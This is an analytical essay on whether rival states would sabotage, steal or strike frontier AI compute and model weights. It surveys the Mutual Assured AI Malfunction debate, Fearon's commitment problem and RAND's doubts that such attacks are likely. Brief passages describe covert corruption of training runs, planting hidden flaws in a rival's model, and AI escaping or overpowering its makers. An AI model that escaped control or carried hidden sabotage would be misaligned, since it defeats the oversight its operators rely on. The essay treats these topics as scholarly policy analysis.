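# Would rival states attack, sabotage or steal frontier AI? Intervention against compute and model weights

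## What could be attacked or stolen, and why a state might try

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, most of them American, train and run these models on compute, which means specialised chips and the data centres that house them. The largest data centres can draw more electricity than the city of San Diego uses on average. A state that falls behind can try to catch up, or it can interfere with the leader by stealing the models, sabotaging the machines or, at the extreme, bombing them. "Intervention" here means any hostile act by an outsider to take, copy or damage AI assets, or to deny their use.

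Most writers on the subject consider intervention by a rival great power, usually with the United States and China in mind. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, a condition they named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Other writers expect theft, or little intervention of any kind. Much of the disagreement depends on physical facts about the targets and on an argument about war that political scientists developed long before anyone applied it to AI.

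### The targets

The most conspicuous target is the training cluster, a large set of linked AI chips that a developer uses to train a model. The research institute Epoch AI estimates these sites' size from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. The table lists its late-November 2026 figures for the five sites with the most power, plus a large Chinese site from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). "IT power" is the electricity available to the computing hardware alone. An "H100-equivalent" is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

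| Site | Owner | IT power (megawatts) | Compute (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle (for Anthropic) | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene (for OpenAI) | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 |

These are estimates, and according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. An error of that size could easily reverse the order of the top two sites, but it is unlikely to account for the gap between either of them and Horinger. The ranking also changes quickly. New Carlisle led it in early November, and a Microsoft site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. According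 to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

A cluster cannot run without power, so its power supply is also a target. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, but they need about 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads. Substations, transformers and cooling plant stand outside the halls that hold the chips, so an attacker could stop a site without touching the chips.

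Chip factories, further up the supply chain, are another possible target. One Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips in AI data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory and specialised packaging. Damage at this stage would leave existing clusters running but deprive future ones of chips.

Another target is the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. The weights take up little space, despite all the machinery needed to produce them. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Financial Express' *The battle for AI hegemony* calls it the world's largest open-weight system (one whose weights anyone can download). At one or two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 2.8 to 5.6 terabytes, which fits on one large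 hard drive.

Algorithmic knowledge is harder to define. It includes knowing which training methods work, which fail and how to keep a very large run stable. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A rival who learned the results could skip many of those experiments. Some of this knowledge is in code and documents, and much of it is in the heads of staff, whom a foreign service might recruit, coerce or, in the worst case, kill.

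### Who owns them, and how concentrated they are

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, and SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. An attack on Amazon's New Carlisle data center would therefore destroy Amazon's property and interrupt Anthropic's work. An attack on a shared site could disrupt several developers even if the attacker meant to stop only one.

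AI compute is even more concentrated by country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, but that figure counts chips by owner rather than location and excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data on computing clusters, warns that the Chinese numbers are lower bounds because so much of the country's infrastructure is hidden from view. China's share is small on all of these counts, but its exact size is not known outside the country.

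This American compute is spread over many sites. The five largest hold about 28% of the IT power of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, and those 99 are only part of the world's stock. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using an estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents, more than the largest single site holds a year later. A leading developer already works across several campuses. The compute is concentrated in one country and in the hands of a few companies, but an attacker who wanted to stop a leading developer altogether would have to hit many buildings.

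### What can be destroyed and what can be copied

An attacker can destroy a compute cluster but can hardly carry it off, whereas a thief can copy model weights but almost nobody can destroy them. This difference shapes nearly every argument about intervention.

A state could seize a million installed chips, with the cooling and wiring they depend on, only by occupying the site with an army. Smugglers do move individual chips and servers, and the evidence that Epoch AI gathered for its smuggling estimate includes sale contracts and photographs of banned chips inside China. But smuggling diverts chips through trade, a few crates at a time, so it adds to the smuggler's own stock without taking a working cluster from anyone else.

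Model weights are files, so a thief can copy them without removing the original, and the owner may never notice. To destroy them, an attacker would have to find every copy, including backups and the copies in each data centre that serves the model to customers. This is practically impossible for an open-weight model like Kimi K3, because anyone can download the weights.

Sabotage and theft have different effects. Wrecking a cluster delays the victim but gives the attacker no new ability, and the delay is perhaps short, since the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. Stealing weights gives the thief a model roughly as good as the victim's on the day of the theft, but it doesn't slow the victim's next one. The thief also has to run the stolen model, and a country with a tenth of the world's compute can run fewer copies of it than a country with seven times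 as much. A state that wants to keep up has good reason to steal. If it fears the model its rival will train next year, only damage or denial would remove the danger.

### Kinds of intervention

The four aims in the definition do not apply equally well to every target. *Taking* an asset deprives the owner of it and gives it to the attacker. For AI, that would mean seizing chips in transit or overrunning a site, and it is the least practical of the four. *Copying* covers the theft of weights and algorithmic secrets, and also distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. *Damage* ranges from corrupting software to using explosives. *Denial* stops the owner from obtaining or using something without necessarily breaking it, as a blockade of chip shipments would. Export controls on chips have the same aim but are lawful, so they fall outside the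 definition, though the country denied the chips may see little difference.

How visible an attack is matters as much as its aim. In a covert operation, the victim does not know it has been attacked. For example, a training run might fail and the engineers blame a bug. In a deniable operation, the victim knows it has been attacked but cannot prove by whom, so the outcome depends on attribution, which means establishing who carried out the attack. In an overt attack, the attacker is known and may even announce it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a range from covert operations that degrade training runs to physical strikes on data centres.

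Keeping an attack secret lowers the risk of retaliation, but a victim who blames a bug has no reason to change course. An attacker who wants to deter as well as delay must therefore reveal something about the attack, and the more it reveals, the more likely retaliation becomes.

### Preventive and preemptive attack

Two motives for striking first are easily confused. A state makes a preemptive attack because it believes the enemy is about to strike. It makes a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even if the rival has no plan to attack anyone. Hitting an enemy's cyber command hours before an expected assault is preemptive, while hitting a half-built training cluster because of what the finished cluster might produce in two years is preventive. Not everyone uses the terms this way. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, writes "pre-emptive"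 for a war to keep a rival from reaching superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks), which is preventive as defined here.

The standard analysis of both is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon. He compares preemption to two gunslingers with no sheriff. Each prefers peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back, and neither can convincingly promise not to. Between states, this becomes a problem when striking first raises the probability of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of the prize's value. Suppose, for illustration, that a state wins with probability 0.7 if it strikes first and 0.3 if it waits. If the combined costs are less than the difference, 0.4 of the prize's value, then however the prize is divided, at least one state would do better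 by launching a surprise attack.

Fearon doubts that this explains many wars by itself. European leaders held extreme views about the advantage of moving first in July 1914, but he does not find even them reasoning that one side would want to attack whatever they settled. He thinks preventive motives have mattered more, and cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Prevention also fits AI best, since the worry is about what a rival's systems will be able to do after a few more rounds of training.

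### The commitment problem

It is hard to explain why sensible governments would fight a preventive war. If both sides roughly agree on who would win, each should prefer a settlement that gives it about what it would expect from fighting, without the destruction. Of the explanations for why such settlements fail, Fearon takes two most seriously. The first is that states hide their strength or resolve and so misjudge each other. The second is the commitment problem, which arises even when neither side has secrets. A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to exploit its future strength. It can reopen any deal later, and no court above states can hold it to its word.

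In an illustrative example with invented numbers, two states, one of them declining, divide a prize worth 1 a year. They value each future year at 0.9 of the year before it, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10 in total. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole prize from then on, but the declining state would lose 2 from the fighting itself.

Suppose the declining state would win a war today with probability 0.6. War now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 to it. Next year its chance of winning will fall to 0.2 and stay there. War would then be worth 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 0, so the stronger rival would not have to offer it anything from next year on. The rival can offer at most the whole of this year's prize to keep the peace, which makes peace worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 to the declining state. Since 4 is more than 1, the declining state fights.

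If the declining state's chance of winning instead falls only to 0.55, war next year would be worth 3.5 to it, and the rival will have to leave it at least that much. Peace today is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, slightly more than the 4 it would get from war now, so there is no war. Fearon's general condition for an attack is δp₂ − p₁ > C(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the *rising* state's chances of winning now and later, δ is the discount factor and C is the declining state's cost of war. The left side is 0.32 in the first case and 0.005 in the second, and the right side is 0.02 in both, so the condition holds only in the first.

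If the cost of war is instead 50, as between nuclear powers, war now is worth 6 − 50 = −44. Even certain victory would be worth 10 − 50 = −40. Surrendering the entire prize for ever would be worth 0, so a state does better not to fight, however fast its power is declining.

According to Fearon, the declining state in this story fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. It can fear this without expecting an attack or thinking its rival wicked.

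The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows in general that bargaining breaks down when power shifts, within a single period, by more than the two sides save by not fighting. Preemption works through the same mechanism, because a state that declines to strike first gives its opponent the advantage of doing so. In the example above (with the cost back at 2), suppose the chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.2 in eight yearly steps of 0.05. At each step the rising state can offer enough to keep the peace, so the declining state ends up as weak as it would after a sudden drop but never has a reason to fight. On this theory, a forecast that AI will transform military power over thirty years is much less alarming than a forecast that it will do so in eighteen months.

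The theory also predicts that a declining state will attack, while a rising state will wait because it expects to be stronger later. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that this fits some important cases badly. They count Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak but rising states that went to war anyway. Applied to AI, the theory implies that the country losing ground has the motive to intervene, but these cases are a reason not to rule out intervention by the country gaining ground.

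For AI, much depends on the size of the prize. At a war cost of 50, the declining state in the first case would attack only if the prize were worth more than 10 a year, ten times the original figure. Some writers think the stakes could be that high because they fear a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to impose one's will on all rivals and keep that position. Delaney thinks a country that alone possessed superintelligence would have a more than 50% chance of gaining such an advantage, and notes that no earlier promise could then restrain it. A reader who had looked into the same question put the chance below 10%. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) leave open whether such an advantage is possible, but argue that believing in it may be enough to prompt an attack. A government convinced that its survival was at stake might accept even some risk of nuclear war.

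The other way the answer could change is if the attacker can act without losing as much as it would in a war. It might lose only about 2 from sabotage that stayed limited, compared with 50 from open war, and then the first case applies again. But sabotage postpones the shift in power without winning the attacker the prize, and the attacker has to weigh the months it gains against the chance that the victim retaliates with something much larger.

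## The view that rivals will sabotage any bid for AI dominance

In a paper published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang say they expect states to risk retaliation to stop a rival's bid for AI dominance. They think the prospect of sabotage could keep the peace, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

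Hendrycks and colleagues argue from the position of a state whose rival is close to superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it may gain weapons nobody can match and the means to keep inventing more, a gap the paper compares to the one between the conquistadors and the Aztecs. If the rival loses control, the AI endangers everyone, including states that had no part in building it. The lagging state's survival is at stake either way, so it has reason to disable the project before it is finished. The leader can follow the same reasoning and should therefore be deterred from making the attempt, which is why the argument leads to deterrence rather than war.

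The commitment problem already makes a leading state's promise of good behaviour hard to believe. In this argument, even a fully believed promise would not be enough, because the state could not guarantee that its AI would keep obeying it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that the state's own allies would have grounds for alarm.

The threat is aimed mainly at what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research and development entirely on their own, rather than at AI development in general. Rivals can tolerate a lead of a few months while progress is steady, but if research speeds up enormously, the same lead could become a huge gap in ability. The argument is therefore consistent with the United States and China being close today, but it depends on a recursion producing a very large jump.

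### The ladder of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible responses from mild to severe on an escalation ladder. Espionage is the mildest. Intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building and where, so that their government can decide whether to act and against what. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil a training run so that the finished model performs badly. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, as a precedent.

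If covert sabotage fails, a state might launch an overt cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply. The next step is a physical strike on the data centre, which, according to the paper, some leaders may consider but probably won't need. The most extreme step is wider hostilities, in which a state threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's list in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* is harsher and includes assassinating leading researchers and using nuclear weapons against AI infrastructure. He thinks China would be much less likely to use the severe measures than the mild ones.

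An escalation ladder lets a state start with small steps and watch how its rival responds. Each step also shows that the state is serious, which makes its threat to take the next one more believable. Covert sabotage is a poor way to show this. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, which is hard to square with methods that appeal mainly because they go unnoticed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the general risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can trace a particular attack. For example, Delaney suggests that a rival could plant hidden flaws in a model, or just claim to have done so, and the victim's government might then hesitate to trust the model with military work.

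The paper's escalation ladder does not list theft as a separate step. A defender of the paper, commenting on a critical article, said that stealing model weights is arguably a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. If so, a lagging state that can steal weights has less need to damage its rival's systems.

### Why the leader could not simply defend itself

One response to the threat is to build the training cluster underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and push total spending into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Cooling such a large machine underground is difficult, and replacing its chips later might be impossible. An underground site would not protect the cluster from hackers or disloyal staff. Rivals would also have years to attack the unfinished site or threaten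 something else the builder values.

Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI companies remarkably lax, and say that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Their argument requires only that defence be slow, because a developer that spends several years fortifying its cluster may lose the lead it wanted to protect.

This reasoning is strongest when the target is a single huge site. A developer can also spread its machines over more campuses without building underground. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published in the same month as the paper, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

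### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default because it follows from existing vulnerabilities and needs no treaty. They still think it has to be maintained, and they draw on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed exposed to the other's weapons. The equivalent for AI would be an understanding not to fortify data centres. Even a rumour of fortification might persuade a rival that it had to act soon.

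Governments would also tell each other in advance which kinds of sabotage belong to which rung, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack on a cluster for the start of a general war. Developers would build their largest sites far from cities, so that a strike would endanger fewer people. Inspection would help rivals tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer services. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day do the inspecting and report only whether a site complied, without revealing the owner's secrets. They also want states to improve their cyberweapons against AI projects, to reduce the need for missiles.

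Proponents of this view would prefer the standoff to end eventually, with states moving slowly towards superintelligence under joint supervision and an agreement on how to share the benefits. They say they are not advocating attacks.

Delaney notes that someone who favours MAIM should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals must be able to monitor those companies and hack them successfully. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. A company following all of this advice would need security that stops criminals but still lets in a foreign intelligence service. That may be achievable, since great powers have far better hackers, but it leaves little margin for error as AI makes hacking easier.

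### Why racing might defeat itself

Three months earlier, Katzke and Futerman (2024) had argued from similar premises in *The Manhattan Trap* against an American crash programme to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Supporters of such a programme assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that a race to build superintelligence would be self-defeating.

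If AI would let its first owner overcome everyone else's nuclear deterrent, rivals who knew this would have reason to attack beforehand. They might gamble that a limited strike would lead only to a limited war. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict. Better security does not solve the problem, because rivals who cannot keep pace by spying on the project have more reason to use force.

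They see three ways the leader might avoid sabotage. Its rivals might not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race to win. It might hide its progress, though construction and energy use would probably reveal it. Or its rivals might believe they could win themselves, but that would require a race so close that nobody could slow down for safety without risking defeat.

A state that achieved AI dominance despite its rivals would still face dangers at home. An AI that could overpower the world's armies could also overpower its makers, and the sudden leap needed to get so far ahead would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if the makers kept control, the few people in command of the AI could overrule every other institution in their country, so an American project meant to defend democracy might end up destroying it.

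Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma. In the more familiar prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their table fits this description only if the column player's payoff comes first in each pair.)

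Suppose a state believes its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* to the state, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could survive with imperfect verification and little enforcement.

The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. Someone who thinks a lone winner would do better than two restrained rivals might change it to 12, which would make racing the better choice at every value of *p*. Katzke and Futerman set the payoff low because they expect a lone racer to face war, loss of control or tyranny. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, so the 2 is a judgement about how bad racing would be, and someone confident of controlling the AI need not share it.

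Katzke and Futerman also disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about enforcement. They hope that once leaders understand the danger, the prospect of conflict will be sufficient enforcement. Hendrycks and Khoja think that wary states would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without some way to detect and stop violations, and that the threat of sabotage would push states to negotiate one.

### How far the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds

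The name MAIM is modeled on MAD, or mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being struck first. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that they think made MAD work, and find that MAIM does not clearly meet any of them.

| Condition | Nuclear attack | AI development and sabotage, according to Wildeford and Delaney |
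|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | A missile launch | No single event marks the danger |
| Visible warning | Launches show up in time to respond | Projects may be secret, and outsiders may misjudge open ones |
| Known attacker | Clear | AI could help disguise an attack |
| Ability to hit back survives | Very likely | Unclear |
| The response succeeds | Very likely | Uncertain, since developers can rebuild or move |
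| The weapon stays under control | Very hard to lose control | Loss of control is plausible |
| Both sides understand the situation | Yes | Not yet |

Some of these objections do not count against MAIM. The objections in the rows on the attacker's identity and on retaliation assume that MAIM is a contest in which one side's AI attacks and the other side's AI retaliates. The paper's defender pointed out that MAIM concerns attacks *on* AI projects, and that the source of a missile strike is usually clear. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the theory does not depend on retaliation, because a state would sabotage a project it found threatening even if nobody had attacked it first. If anything, the objection in the row on loss of control supports their case, since an AI that might escape gives rivals another reason to stop it.

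A more serious difficulty is where to draw the red line. MAD deters the *use* of weapons, so each side could own thousands of warheads without provoking a response. MAIM deters *development*, which has no clear boundary between permitted and forbidden work. A leader could gradually add computing power and automate its research without ever taking a step that seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AI systems doing research autonomously would be recognisable, and that a threat can work without an exact threshold. They point to American generals' hints of a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody has taken down the power grid, but this is weak evidence that such a threat works, because rivals may have other reasons to leave the grid alone. A government also knows when its grid has failed, whereas it might easily miss or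 misread a rival's research progress, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues.

Deterring development also changes who moves first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. Nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after any attack, which made striking first pointless, whereas MAIM relies on striking first. Rehman and colleagues feared that the two sides would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

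Punishment under MAIM is also milder and less certain than under nuclear deterrence. A country that starts a nuclear war can expect to lose its cities, while one that bids for AI dominance may lose only its AI project. Rehman and colleagues object that a state would also lose the project by halting it, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

The strength of this objection depends on how likely sabotage is to work and how much further harm it does. Let *V* be the value of superintelligence to the leader, *q* the chance that sabotage stops the project, and *K* any harm from sabotage beyond the loss of the project. If halting is worth 0, racing is worth (1 − *q*)*V* − *qK*. When *K* is 0, racing is better at any *q* below 1, as Rehman and colleagues say. But if *V* is 10 and sabotage works nine times in ten, halting is better when *K* is above about 1.1. If sabotage works only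 half the time, *K* has to exceed 10.

*K* is probably above zero. The threat is directed at a recursion, so a leader that gave up the recursion could keep its data centres and paying customers, which it might lose in an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect rivals to increase the pressure if the leader persists, and to force it to spend heavily on protection. But raising *K* is dangerous for the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

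The comparison with MAD is weakest when one side is far behind. A nuclear exchange would destroy both powers' cities, but the weaker power has much less to lose in an exchange of sabotage. Since the United States has roughly seven times China's AI compute, it would lose roughly seven times as much compute if each side wrecked half of the other's. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, since it cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state like Russia might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

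The "mutual" in the name is therefore misleading. A threat to AI projects restrains the leader, but the laggard is restrained mostly by fear of retaliation against something else. A threat also works only if the threatened state expects to be left alone when it complies, and a laggard benefits from damage to the leader's clusters even when the leader complies. The laggard would have to promise not to attack a compliant leader, so both sides now face the commitment problem, which the comparison with MAD makes easy to miss. Delaney's partial answer is that a China worried enough to sabotage American projects would probably also accept limits on its own in exchange for an American slowdown.

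### Coercion or self-defence

Rehman and colleagues also object that a threat to sabotage another country's AI development is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. In their view, the attempt to gain total dominance is the coercive act, and a threat to stop it preserves the balance of power.

A threat can be both coercive and defensive. The two sides' real disagreement is about whether building a very capable AI amounts to seeking dominance. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most people regard training a model as normal and legitimate, and a missile attack on a data centre as unacceptable. For MAIM to work, people would have to come to see a large enough training run as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this shift to happen as officials come to understand the stakes, and remark that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

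Their case is much stronger against a project in which AI autonomously builds better AI, and whose owner has refused inspection, than against a company training its next product. But they also say that if a rival hardens its project and carries on despite negotiation and milder sabotage, other states will have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions. That inference is unsafe, because a state whose projects keep being sabotaged has an innocent reason to harden them, and its rival could easily read the precaution as proof of guilt.

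Timing makes self-defence harder to claim. Hendrycks and Khoja describe maiming as preemption against an imminent threat. In the terms used here it is prevention, because the rival is not about to attack anyone. A state can claim self-defence most persuasively when the danger is close, but sabotage is safest for it while the danger is still distant. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections, getting from recursion to superintelligence takes months to years, which would leave time to act on clear evidence. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks, in which case a state that waited for the recursion to begin might act too late.

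### Forecast, recommendation and official attitudes

Wildeford and Delaney complained that the 2025 paper did not make clear whether it was predicting sabotage or recommending a world that relies on it. The paper's defender agreed that this could have been clearer. According to the defender, the paper predicts that states can cripple rival projects and have reason to, and it recommends that they should keep those projects vulnerable even as technology makes them easier to hide or protect.

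Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps, assuming that the United States is in the lead. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. The first two steps alone come to 42%, so his numbers imply a 17% chance that China sabotages American AI effectively and the United States carries on. These are one researcher's guesses, but they help to show how the prediction could be right about sabotage but wrong about peace. Peace requires more than a willingness to sabotage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, including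 a red line that others can monitor and a threat that outweighs the gain from crossing it.

The recommendation depends on other judgements. Delaney notes that someone who thinks AI will be nearly impossible to control without a long pause may accept some strikes and some risk of escalation to get one. Someone more worried about nuclear war, or about sharing the future with the Chinese government, will want to avoid the standoff altogether.

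Hendrycks and Khoja restated the theory in a September 2025 essay. They keep the parallel with MAD only as a teaching aid and instead compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also lower the standard for success. MAIM would need to hold only for some years, until states could agree on something easier to verify. Even if it failed to stop a determined rival, it could be useful by slowing that rival down or steering it towards less dangerous methods. This version is easier to defend than the original, but it offers only repeated disruption of a determined rival, which is much less than a peace in which nobody dares to try.

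The Center for AI Safety, which supports the theory, has urged policymakers to put the strategy into action, but the available evidence suggests that governments have not embraced it. Mazarr, writing after the September essay, judged that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking in the theory's terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay ahead. According to most reports, Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model.

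A threat cannot deter either government if neither has it in mind. However, the lower rungs of the escalation ladder do not depend on anyone adopting the doctrine. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when the stakes are low.

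## The view that states are unlikely to attack

Attacking a rival's AI projects is a far bigger commitment than spying on them or preparing to disrupt them, and several researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, expect governments to decide against it. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, could lead states to war, and conclude that the probability is low in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

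### Four things a government would weigh

Burdette and Demelash base these conclusions on four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well preventive options would work, what those options would cost, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable. This list comes from a later version of the paper, as quoted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025).

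An attack is most tempting if leaders expect AGI to quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the first mover's lead to last. If AI instead spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up. This applies Powell's point about the speed of power shifts to a technology that may be invented quickly but adopted slowly, since an army with access to a highly capable model still has to buy equipment and retrain its officers.

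The effectiveness of an attack depends on whether it would stop the attacker's decline or only delay it. An attack can also harm the attacker, including through the victim's retaliation. When Burdette and Demelash discuss whether a threat is inevitable, they include excessive demands from a stronger rival as well as armed conflict. A state that expects tolerable relations with a stronger rival has little reason to fight it. Britain, for example, let the United States overtake it around 1900 without a war.

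The following rough formula and its numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Let *L* be the harm a state would suffer if a hostile rival became dominant, *s* the chance that the shift in power happens, and *h* the chance that the stronger rival would exploit it. Let *e* be the share of the danger that an attack would remove, and *C* the losses the state would expect from attacking. An attack is worthwhile when *s* × *h* × *e* × *L* is greater than *C*.

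Suppose that *L* is 100, that a nuclear war would do 200 units of harm, and that an attack carries a 10% risk of one, so that *C* is 20. If *s* and *h* are both 0.5 and *e* is 0.4, the attack removes only 10 units of expected harm, half of *C*. Because the factors are multiplied, a low value for any one of them lowers the whole product, so a government has to be fairly confident about all of them to justify an attack. The exception is a government that thinks war is coming whatever it does. *C* may look small to that government, because it will count only the difference between fighting now and fighting later.

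### Why war looks unlikely

Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios in which preventive pressures could lead to war. They mainly compare a state that attacks before its rival has AGI with a state that has AGI and attacks to keep its monopoly.

Nearly every factor makes attacking a bad choice for the state that is behind. It would be risking a war now over a forecast. The rival's compute is scattered, so a limited strike would leave most of it working, and a strike large enough to disable more would look like the start of a general war. If the rival is the United States or China, it also has nuclear weapons.

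Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, consider a race dangerous but see similar reasons to doubt that states would fight over one. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers who have never dealt with it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not work. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless.

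In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI would leave both sides vulnerable to nuclear attack. If he is right, nuclear weapons would discourage states from attacking a rival's AI program, because an attack would remain very dangerous for the attacker. A state that lost the race would also have less to fear, because its own arsenal would still deter an invasion.

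In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak apply this scepticism to AI and war more broadly. The broader question matters because a government that would never choose a preventive war could still end up at war by mistake. Rendall and colleagues worry that automated weapons will leave less time for decisions in a crisis. They also point out that governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two governments might each go to war expecting to win. The four variables are of little help in assessing wars that begin in these ways.

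The finding also does not rule out hostile acts short of war. The working paper of May 2025 compared two kinds of preventive *war*. The abstract of the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, describes the probability of war as low and then compares preventive *attacks*, which do not always lead to war. Someone could accept both the RAND finding and the 42% chance of effective Chinese sabotage that Delaney's estimates imply.

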